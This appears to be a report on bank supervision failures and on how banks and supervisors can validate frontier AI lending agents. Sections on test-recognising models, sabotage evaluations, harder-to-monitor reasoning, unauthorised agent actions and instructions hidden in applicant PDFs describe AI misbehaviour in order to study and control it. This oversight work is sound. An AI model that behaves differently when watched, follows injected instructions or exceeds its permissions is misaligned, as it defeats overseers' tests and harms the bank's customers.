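In early 2006 an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that supervisors did not have to give the panel any financial analysis of the bank. An analyst with basic training could have shown the panel how fast the bank was growing and how much it relied on market funding.

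A commentary in Emirates 24/7 argues that preparing for Basel II had distracted the FSA from funding risk. The timing fits, but the auditors' criticisms suggest a simpler explanation, that the team was too small and rarely visited the bank. The FSA concluded that even acceptable supervision might not have saved the bank, and the chairman of its consumer panel cited this conclusion in Insurance Age's *Consumer panel responds to Northern Rock review*. The panel would have liked independent auditors to check that work, understandably, since the conclusion was convenient for the FSA. But the conclusion may be right, because supervisors who had raised the alarm in early 2007 would still have needed to find the bank another source of tens of billions of pounds.

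### The London Whale: dependence on the bank's account

In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies default. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, the office's trader in London, the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on the positions.

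The office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row that January. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, and its reported risk fell by about half, according to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank later found that it had implemented the model badly and went back to the old one.

JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the person who developed the model had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, for example, the spreadsheet would give 20% (2 divided by 10) instead of 40% (2 divided by 5). The investigators thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility, although they could not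 tell exactly how much it had reduced the VaR.

The bank had independent validators, as supervisors had long expected. The validators approved the model under time pressure, after limited testing, and on the understanding that the office would automate the spreadsheets, which it never did. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued SR 11-7 nine months earlier, so the case is an early example of a bank that had the required validation unit but lacked effective challenge.

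The OCC was JPMorgan's main bank supervisor. It had about 65 examiners based at the bank, according to 2012 testimony by its head, Thomas Curry, and could call on a unit of specialist economists. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that the OCC had received reports showing that the office was breaking its risk limits, and had been told of a new model that would sharply reduce the office's VaR. The OCC did not investigate the breaches, question the model, or react when the bank left important information about the office's performance out of its regular reports. After newspapers wrote about the trades in April 2012, the OCC at first accepted the bank's explanation that the trades were a hedge, meaning protection against other losses.

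The bank had plenty of other warnings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the office had broken several other risk limits, one of them by more than 1,000%, and that managers had ignored the breaches or raised the limits. A different risk model had indicated possible losses of about $6.3 billion, close to the actual loss, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". Traders and analysts repeatedly argued that the bank's measures overstated the risk. Risk measures are sometimes too cautious, so an outsider needs to know who is making that argument and what they would gain if it were accepted.

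The subcommittee blamed JPMorgan for hiding losses and misinforming its supervisor, the OCC, and blamed the OCC for weak oversight. The OCC ordered the bank to improve its controls in January 2013 and fined it $300 million that September. OCC examiners could have questioned the failure in January 2012, a year before the order.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank: slow escalation

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term US government and government-backed bonds. These bonds are very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise.

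The bank used a model to estimate how rising rates would affect its value. The bonds would lose value, but the deposits would partly make up for it, because a bank benefits from paying depositors little when market rates are high. The longer the bank assumes depositors will leave their money in, the bigger this estimated benefit. By the model's estimates, the bank had broken its own limits on this risk several times since 2017. In April 2022 the bank began assuming its deposits would stay longer, which lowered its reported risk even though it still held the same bonds.

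Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). He found that examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for this risk when it failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. At the time, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors were still preparing an enforcement agreement that would have required it to fix some of its problems.

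Barr blamed the bank's managers first, and then supervisors who did not appreciate how serious the problems were and did not make the bank fix them fast enough. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion and to reduce the burden on banks. Barr linked this to a change in policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the explanation. Whichever of them is right, examiners were still building their case after rates had risen and the bonds had lost much of their value.

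Signature Bank in New York failed two days later, after its own run. Models played a smaller part in its failure. The FDIC, its main federal supervisor, blamed managers who had pursued rapid growth without adequate controls and relied too heavily on deposits above the insurance limit. The FDIC also acknowledged in *FDIC's Supervision of Signature Bank* (2023) that it should have escalated its concerns sooner. Since 2020, an average of about 40% of its positions for supervising large banks in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. Some planned reviews of Signature were late or never took place.

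### Too little expertise, or too little action

A supervisor can fail because it does not understand a problem, or because it understands enough and does not act. More experts will fix the first failure but may do little about the second. Most of these cases involved some of both:

| Case | Main failures of supervision | Would more modelling expertise have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The supervisor's own model aged, in a rule that was hard to change | Not without a way to update the rule and political support for doing so |
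| Bear Stearns | Approval before checking; too few experts; known risks not acted on | Possibly, if the experts had arrived before approval and could impose limits |
| Northern Rock | Too few staff; little contact; attention to credit more than funding | Probably not; ordinary financial analysis was missing |
| JPMorgan Chase | Dependence on the bank's account; broken limits not investigated | It might have exposed the bad model, but the OCC had experts and did not use them |
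| Silicon Valley Bank | Known weaknesses; slow escalation | Probably not; the risk was simple and examiners had noticed it |
| Signature Bank | Vacant posts; slow escalation | More examiners would have helped more than modellers |

Bear Stearns is the best example of why regulators should hire experts. The SEC had three people monitoring each firm, mainly through meetings and informal discussions, and no team that small could have tested the mortgage models of a large investment bank. With more specialists, the SEC could have made its own estimate of what falling house prices would do to Bear Stearns. That might have made the staff more willing to act, because it is much easier to demand change with a loss estimate than with a general worry about unfinished reviews. Willingness to act therefore depends partly on expertise, since examiners who cannot answer a bank's technical arguments may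 give way even when they are right.

At JPMorgan, by contrast, an examiner could have seen that something was odd without advanced mathematics. A trading office broke its limit, changed its model and reported half as much risk within days. An ordinary examiner could have asked why, then called an economist to look at the spreadsheets. Silicon Valley Bank's change of assumption should have prompted the same question. In both cases the bank got back within a limit by changing how it measured risk instead of reducing the risk. Whenever a model change greatly reduces reported risk, a supervisor could compare the old and new models on the same positions and keep the old limit in force until somebody has explained the difference.

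Acting early is also unpleasant because the supervisor has to impose a definite cost on a bank to prevent a loss that may never happen, often while the bank is profitable and meets every formal requirement. If OFHEO had demanded much more capital in 2006, for example, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might have had to shrink or raise their fees, and borrowers would have found mortgages harder to get. Frame and colleagues think this could have made the financial crisis worse. Automatic penalties, such as the higher multiplier for poor backtesting results, avoid some of this difficulty because nobody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, but they work only for faults that the rule's writers anticipated.

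The inquiries probably make the right decision look easier than it was. Investigators read old memos knowing which warning mattered, whereas supervisors record concerns about many banks that never fail. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings are less damning than they sound, because similar banks had about ten each and most of them survived. Supervisors should have noticed the combination of so many findings with very fast growth and a large share of uninsured deposits.

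### Failures that never happened

Supervisors often reply that the public sees only their mistakes. If an examiner persuades a bank to fix a model, the bank does not collapse and nobody holds an inquiry. Examination reports are confidential, so customers may never learn there was a problem. This argument is reasonable, but an ineffective supervisor could also make it. To test it, researchers need to compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision.

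The Federal Reserve's supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in each of its twelve districts. A bank that ranks among the top five in one district might be too small to do so in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares top-five banks with banks of similar size and business that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-five banks received more hours of supervision, had safer loans and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

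The comparison is persuasive because a bank's rank depends partly on neighbouring banks, which have little to do with how well it is run. However, it measures the effect of more supervision on banks that are already supervised, and it does not separate model checks from examiners' other work. An extra hour spent on a VaR model might be more or less useful than an extra hour spent on loan files.

Supervision can fail when examiners leave. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that institutions in the district then took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere, and that their later failures were costly. There were fewer people to examine the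 institutions, though the rules had not changed and the institutions had not become harder to understand.

Supervisors' willingness to act also makes a measurable difference. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank, and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often. More banks failed in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. The paper found little evidence that state examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks. Differences in resources and concern for the local economy seemed to explain the leniency better.

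## Which of the validation tests still work on frontier AI models?

In 2000 the OCC named three ways to check a model: review its logic, compare it with other models, and compare its predictions with later events. A bank that licenses an AI lending agent can try all three, but how well each works depends on the task. The bank can check a salary figure the same day, but may wait years to learn whether a loan was a good idea.

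### What is left of the logic to review

Supervisors call a review of a model's logic a test of conceptual soundness. A validator can read a credit score's formula, see that missed payments lower the score, and ask whether they lower it by a sensible amount. A frontier model has no such formula. Training sets its billions of parameters automatically, and no accepted theory explains why they produce one answer rather than another. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2025), say that banks generally cannot explain how their AI works or makes decisions.

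Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the US bank Wells Fargo adapt the test in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*. They want validators to review the published research on the underlying model, the reasons for choosing it, the instructions it receives, and the quality of any data the bank uses to adapt it. They call it "virtually impossible" to check the data that the developer trained it on. Their proposed checks are sensible, but they mostly assess whether the bank chose and set up the model carefully.

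Validators can still review the parts around the model as they did before. If a fixed tool converts fortnightly pay into yearly income, a validator can read the code and confirm that it multiplies by 26. If a vendor moves more of the calculation out of the model and into such tools, validators can check more of it this way.

The agent can also explain its answers, but the explanation may not reflect how it produced them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. In 132 cases a model made an error while carrying out a simple text procedure, and in 42 of those it worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer. Most of the errors came from small, fast models, which a vendor might well choose to save money.

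Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Interpretability research, the closest thing to a review of a model's logic, tries to explain the model's behaviour from its internal workings. Two leading teams have turned away from its most ambitious version. Anthropic's team used to aim at a full account of a model's mechanisms, but Lindsey writes that it now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

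Tools for narrower questions are improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes a list of internal numbers in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain information about the numbers. Training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, however, and the researchers used other methods to confirm their findings. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

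A bank's validators cannot use these tools on a closed model, because they see only its inputs and outputs. They could use the tools on an open-weight model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for several popular ones. The bank would need staff who can interpret the results, and it might have to accept a less capable model.

### Rival models that share mistakes

Comparison works best when the alternative does the same job but makes different mistakes. Another developer's frontier model is an obvious candidate. The bank could give both models the same 500 loan files and closely review every file where they disagree.

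Comparing the answers of rival models would probably miss many errors. Kelly and colleagues built their test from 136 groups of four closely related questions and put each question to each model six times. In groups where at least three models failed, an average of 61% of the failed attempts were on a single question, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they came from three different companies. Agreement between rival models therefore gives the bank only weak evidence that they are right.

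People are a better comparison because they find different things hard than the models do. In the same study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did some of their worst work when counting objects and reading text in images, two of the easiest categories for people. A loan officer who rereads scanned pay stubs is checking something the agent may be bad at, but a validator who picks test files that look difficult to a person may miss the tasks the agent gets wrong.

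Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest comparing a generative model with a simpler alternative, partly to find out whether the bank needs the complicated one. The bank's existing credit score could serve as the alternative for checking the agent's recommendations. If the agent recommends a loan to an applicant whose score is too low, somebody should read the file. As with the Basel Committee's test portfolios, a disagreement does not show which side is wrong, but focusing on disagreements greatly reduces the number of files a person has to read.

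Supervisors could compare AI systems across banks. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a direct software link through which a supervisor's AI could test how a bank's AI responds, and they consider it technically straightforward. Comparing the responses would quickly expose a bank whose AI behaved differently from the rest, but would be much less likely to expose a fault that all the banks' AIs inherited from the same underlying model.

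### Quick outcomes and slow ones

Comparison with outcomes carries over best when the agent makes the same narrow decision many times and the bank soon learns the right answer. The lending agent does several jobs, and they differ a lot in this respect:

| Agent's task | When the bank can know the right answer | What a validator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copy income and debts from documents | The same day, if a person rereads the file | Count errors in a random sample |
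| Convert pay into yearly income with a fixed tool | At once | Read and test the code |
| Spot inconsistencies | At once for errors the bank plants; perhaps never for fraud that everyone misses | Plant errors and count how many the agent finds |
| Summarise the file | The same day, though readers may disagree about what matters | Score a sample against a checklist |
| Recommend a decision | After years, and never for applicants the bank refuses | Compare with the credit score and follow defaults |

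Credit models have always been slow to test against loan outcomes, and the delay is a bigger problem for an agent that recommends loans. By the time enough loans have gone bad to judge the agent, the developer will probably have retired the version that recommended them. The loan officer makes the final decision, so the results also reflect the officer's judgement.

The bank could test a new version on old applications whose outcomes it already knows. This is worth doing, but it may overstate the model's accuracy. A model given a 2021 application today may have learned in training that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which no lender knew at the time.

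Summaries are hard to score because there are many good ways to write one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want validators to check whether a summary covers every key point, gets the facts right and reads well. Paying people to grade thousands of summaries is expensive, so they also describe automated checks for invented facts. One uses a language model to test whether each statement follows from the source documents. Another turns the key facts into questions, has a model answer them separately, and compares the answers. A third has the model write several versions and flags disagreements between them.

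They give no error rates for these methods and say that people must always grade a sample to find out how often the automatic grader is wrong. The method that compares several versions can miss a mistake that a model makes every time, because the model then looks perfectly consistent. Kelly and colleagues found that such mistakes are common. On average, about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions they got wrong on all six tries.

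Open-ended use makes all of this harder. If loan officers can type any request, they may start asking the agent to draft refusal letters or interpret tax rules. A good record on pay stubs is no evidence that the agent does those things well.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even for the easiest task, the bank needs a lot of data to show that serious errors are very rare. If the agent fails on a share *p* of files, and one failure does not affect the next, the chance of *n* files in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the bank needs enough clean files to push that chance down to 5%:

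*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a bank that handles 100 applications on each of 250 working days a year, this gives:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean files needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 14 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 12 years |

With one failure, the bank would need more files, about 47,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

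The Basel backtest needed only 250 trading days because it tested a much weaker claim, that losses exceed the VaR on only one day in a hundred. At one result a day, it would take about 120 years to show that something fails less than once in 10,000 days. The lending agent processes many more files, but the bank also needs to know the right answer for each one. If a person takes ten minutes to check a file, 30,000 files take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. A checker who misreads one file in a thousand would also report about 30 false failures, and someone would have to recheck each one.

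When the developer releases a new version, the count starts again. If that happens every six months, the bank collects about 12,500 files per version. Even if all of them are clean, it can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 4,200.

The formula also assumes that the files resemble real use, and even a large clean sample can fail this condition. If 2% of applicants hold several part-time jobs, a clean sample of 30,000 files includes only about 600 of theirs, so the agent could still be getting nearly 1 in 200 of those files wrong. The bank also cannot reach 30,000 by running 300 files 100 times each, because that would show how consistently the agent handles those 300 files but little about how it would handle the next applicant's.

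The formula does not apply to attacks. An applicant who hides instructions in a PDF chose that document because it might work, so its rarity among ordinary files does not show that the risk is low. If the attack succeeds once, other applicants can copy it.

### What validators can learn through the interface

SR 11-7 let banks check purchased models by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, develop this approach for language models, which the current US guidance does not cover. Garcia-Lorite works at the Spanish bank BBVA and Merino at the insurer VidaCaixa. Because a language model can give different answers to the same request, they repeat the request many times and study how often each answer appears. Then they change the wording or add a fact and see how the frequencies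 change.

One of their tests resembles the lending agent's work. They gave Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model the rules for classifying risk and described a borrower with an income of €60,000, yearly debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Debt payments take 40% of income, which the rules class as medium risk. They asked for the classification in five wordings, 100 times each at three levels of randomness.

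The model's answers depended strongly on the wording, and some wordings led it to classify the borrower as high risk. Asking it to review the ratio did not solve the problem, and some attempts at clearer wording made it worse. With one wording, the model's final answer was always correct, but it sometimes began with "High risk" before working out the 40% and correcting itself to medium. If the bank's software reads only the first line, the wrong class goes into the loan file, so a validator has to test the agent together with the software that reads its answers.

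To measure how far a change moves the answers, Garcia-Lorite and Merino use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in each answer's share:

D = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of answer *i* before and after the change. The distance runs from 0, when the shares stay the same, to 1, when the two sets have no answers in common. In another experiment, they asked the model to name the best music album ever. At the lowest randomness setting, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10% of the time. When they told it the user was American, the shares became 36% and 64%, a distance of 0.54. For a Spanish user, the distance was only 0.10.

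An applicant's nationality should not change how the agent reads a pay stub, though it may be a fair reason to recommend a different album. A bank could run the same loan file many times with and without the applicant's nationality, and investigate any difference between the two sets of results that is too large to be chance. It could also keep the results as a baseline and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

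With this method, a short test can miss rare answers entirely. In one version of the album test, 50 runs produced seven different answers and 300 runs produced eleven. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also treat each run as independent, which nobody outside the developer can verify for a closed model. Their experiments used one small model, so the results illustrate the method but don't establish typical error rates for lending agents.

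A validator who runs each file only once can also misjudge how models compare. On a single try, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2%. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often each model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row. The estimates were 92.4% of groups for GPT-6.2 Astra and 63.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored lower partly because it refused to answer some questions. Both would do better on typical bank work, since the researchers chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong.

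An agent's behavior depends on its settings as well as its model version. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A vendor that lowers this setting to save money changes the agent substantially, even though the model's name stays the same. The bank's contract should therefore require notice of changes in settings.

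Even good tests give the bank little influence over the developer. Effective challenge depends on such influence. Validators may have some over the vendor's instructions and the bank's own use of the agent, but a mid-sized bank that finds a fault in a frontier model can usually only report it, work around it or switch to another model.

### Models that recognise a test

A frontier model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case a good result may not carry over to real customers. A VaR model, by contrast, produces the same number whether or not an examiner is watching. In the German study of lending models, the bankers rather than the models probably adapted once the models set their banks' capital requirements.

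*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The team, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions about where a transcript had come from. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, has since had several successors.

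Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, which is different from acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test have little effect on what they do, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to doubt a test, but not proof that the model gamed it.

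Some of this recognition does not appear in a model's answers. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all of them. A bank that only reads its agent's answers would miss this, and experts with far better access also have trouble. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

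The problem is probably smaller for routine lending work, because an agent has no obvious reason to read pay stubs more carefully in a test than in ordinary use. It affects tests for misconduct more, such as whether the agent would hide an error from the loan officer. A model might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation matters.

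Government testers try to measure whether models notice that they are being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests in which models act as AI research assistants and have chances to sabotage safety research. The testers record whether a model says unprompted that it might be in a test, and whether it recognises a test when asked. If the model shows that it has noticed, their software can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try again.

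Banks have an advantage over those testers because they have a large supply of genuine files. A bank can run a new version alongside the old one on live applications, without letting the new version's output affect any decision. Because the files are real, they contain nothing artificial for the agent to notice. For tests that need invented files, the bank could use EvalDetectBench, which works through the ordinary interface, to measure how easily the model spots them. A supervisor that sends the same invented applicants to twenty banks would need to run the same check.

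### Limits on the system instead of proof about the model

Because these tests leave so much uncertain, some validators put more weight on controls and monitoring around the model. Garcia-Lorite and Merino think that no bank can test every way of phrasing a task in advance, and recommend controls that operate while the model runs. *Responsible Innovation* (2025) describes financial institutions moving towards continuous monitoring and repeated validation after launch, because outside developers reveal little about their models.

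Bhattacharyya and colleagues list controls that a bank can apply to a generative model. The bank can restrict the model to one approved task, screen its inputs and outputs, keep records of its use, and have a qualified person review every output before anyone relies on it. The lending agent might be allowed to read a file and write a recommendation, but not to contact the applicant, change a record or release money.

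Statistically, this approach has a strong advantage, because it takes about a twentieth of the testing. Suppose the bank wants no more than 1 wrong income figure in 20,000 to reach a decision. Showing this by testing the agent alone takes about 60,000 files without an error. The bank needs far fewer if it also has a simple program that compares the agent's income figure with the deposits in the applicant's account. About 3,000 files without an error show that the agent errs less than once in 1,000. If the program then catches 59 planted errors out of 59, the bank can be 95% confident that the program catches at least 95% of such errors. Together, these results imply fewer than 1 uncaught error in 20,000, with slightly lower confidence overall.

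The calculation works only if the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones. They may not, because the errors that matter most are those that look plausible. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues classified were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. A similarly small error in a salary figure could match the deposits closely enough to pass. If the bank replaced the simple program with a second frontier model, that model might miss the same errors the agent does.

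Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure a control by comparing how often an unwanted answer appears with and without it. In the album experiment, at the highest randomness setting, telling the model that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon* cut the album's share from 82% to 4%, a reduction of about 95%. When they put the same statement in one message with the question, the album did not appear in 300 runs. That is impressive for one sentence, but 300 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A written instruction is therefore a weak way to stop an agent from doing something serious, and withholding the permission altogether is safer.

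The main objection to this approach is that it leaves the model unexamined, a weakness it shares with the output floor on banks' capital models. The limits may also fail. The unauthorised actions that developers and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests in which people were supposed to control what the agents could reach.

The objection is less serious for an agent that can only read files and make recommendations. The worst it can do is give bad advice, and the bank can measure how often that happens and catch much of it. The objection becomes more serious with each permission the bank adds, because a single failure can do more damage while the evidence about the model stays the same. An agent that can release funds might need a failure rate far below 1 in 10,000, which no bank could demonstrate before the next version was released. Validators could therefore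 approve an agent only for a stated set of permissions and require new tests before the bank adds another.

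## What do financial supervisors now ask of banks that use generative AI?

In April 2026 the three federal agencies that supervise US banks rewrote their guidance on models and left out generative and agentic AI. Generative AI produces new text, images or code, and includes the language models behind lending agents. In November the OCC, one of the three, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use such systems. Neither document creates a new obligation for banks.

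### What replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve calls the April guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The FDIC, which had adopted SR 11-7 in 2017, joined the other two agencies in replacing it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering, and the model risk booklet in its handbook. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and match examinations to each bank's risks.

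The new guidance is narrower and weaker than the old:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory, including homemade spreadsheets | Only "complex" quantitative methods; not simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative and agentic AI |
| Which banks | Banks of all sizes, with details fitted to the bank | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
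| Validators | No stake in the result, enough skill, and authority to get a model changed | Still expert, independent and influential, but the quality of the review matters more than where validators sit |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Force | Guidance that examiners used to criticise banks | No criticism for non-compliance, but possible action over unsafe practices or broken laws |

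The new definition would still cover JPMorgan's faulty VaR model, even though it ran on spreadsheets, because its design was based on statistics. A spreadsheet that a loan department made to add up an applicant's debts would probably not be covered. The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the size threshold if it has many complex models or does business unusual for a community bank.

The change on independence is partly in emphasis. SR 11-7 already said that independence should be judged "by actions and outcomes", and the Federal Reserve still says banks should manage conflicting incentives between developers and validators. But the new text says that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk management. That is true, but it makes an examiner's job harder. Anyone could see that Bear Stearns's validators sat at the same desk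 as its traders, but only someone who understood mortgage models could have judged the rigour of their work.

SR 26-2 also accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before anyone has validated it. In that case, sound practice is to tell users about the model's limits, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Banks probably need this kind of exception, but temporary arrangements can last, as JPMorgan's spreadsheets did.

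### What examiners can still criticise

Under SR 11-7, an examiner could criticise a bank simply for having no list of its models. The Federal Reserve says in SR 26-2 that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote still allows supervisors to act on violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore has to show that the missing list is part of such a violation or practice, which is harder before anything has gone wrong.

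Other changes in 2026 further limited examiners. In August the OCC and FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limit how far back they can look, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). The OCC also published its policy on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which it tells a bank to correct something. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that examiners may issue a notice only for conduct that meets a listed standard, and must tailor it to factors related to financial risk. The OCC may still escalate against a large bank over practices it would treat more leniently at a community bank.

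In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap these limits. She warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her concern is reasonable, because a higher standard of proof would make delays like the one at Silicon Valley Bank more likely. That standard might also spare banks from criticism over trivial faults, which is what the agencies want.

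### The exclusion in a footnote

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance in a single footnote. The footnote calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and says a bank's own risk management should determine what controls it needs. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as models that calculate credit scores.

SR 26-2 can apply to some parts of a loan decision and not others. Suppose a bank large enough to be covered by the guidance uses the lending agent described earlier. The guidance applies to the credit score, but not to the fixed tool that multiplies fortnightly pay by 26, because that is simple arithmetic. It also does not apply to the agent that reads the pay stub, summarises the file and recommends a decision, although the bank's validators understand this part least.

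The footnote may have removed less than it seems to. SR 11-7 covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a written summary of a loan file is not obviously a quantitative estimate, so a bank could have argued that the guidance never covered much of the agent's work. But it could hardly have argued this about an agent that estimates an applicant's income or chance of default. In doubtful cases, SR 11-7 would have led the bank to consult its validators, while the footnote lets the bank decide whether to do so.

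The agencies did not present the exclusion as final. In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request collects views and evidence but does not itself set rules or guidance for banks.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC was the first of the three to give its examiners guidance on AI. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that the OCC described it as the first guidance of its kind.

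The framework's title takes the term "super intelligence" from Executive Order 14434 of autumn 2026. The OCC defines it as everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This includes an agent that copies figures from a pay stub, so the title does not mean that the OCC thinks banks are using machines far cleverer than people. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of tools covered by this definition, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

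The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers other models. It describes sixteen components of a bank's controls and groups them into six pillars, with two components appearing under more than one pillar. Each pillar suggests questions that an examiner could ask about the lending agent:

| Pillar | Components | A question about the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which files may it read, and may it contact applicants? |
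| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What happens to an applicant whose income it gets wrong? |
| Control | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops it from following instructions hidden in a PDF? |
| Oversight | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting | Who is accountable for it, and who sees its error rate? |
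| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can the bank switch it off and still process loans? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge | Did anyone retest it when the vendor changed the model? |

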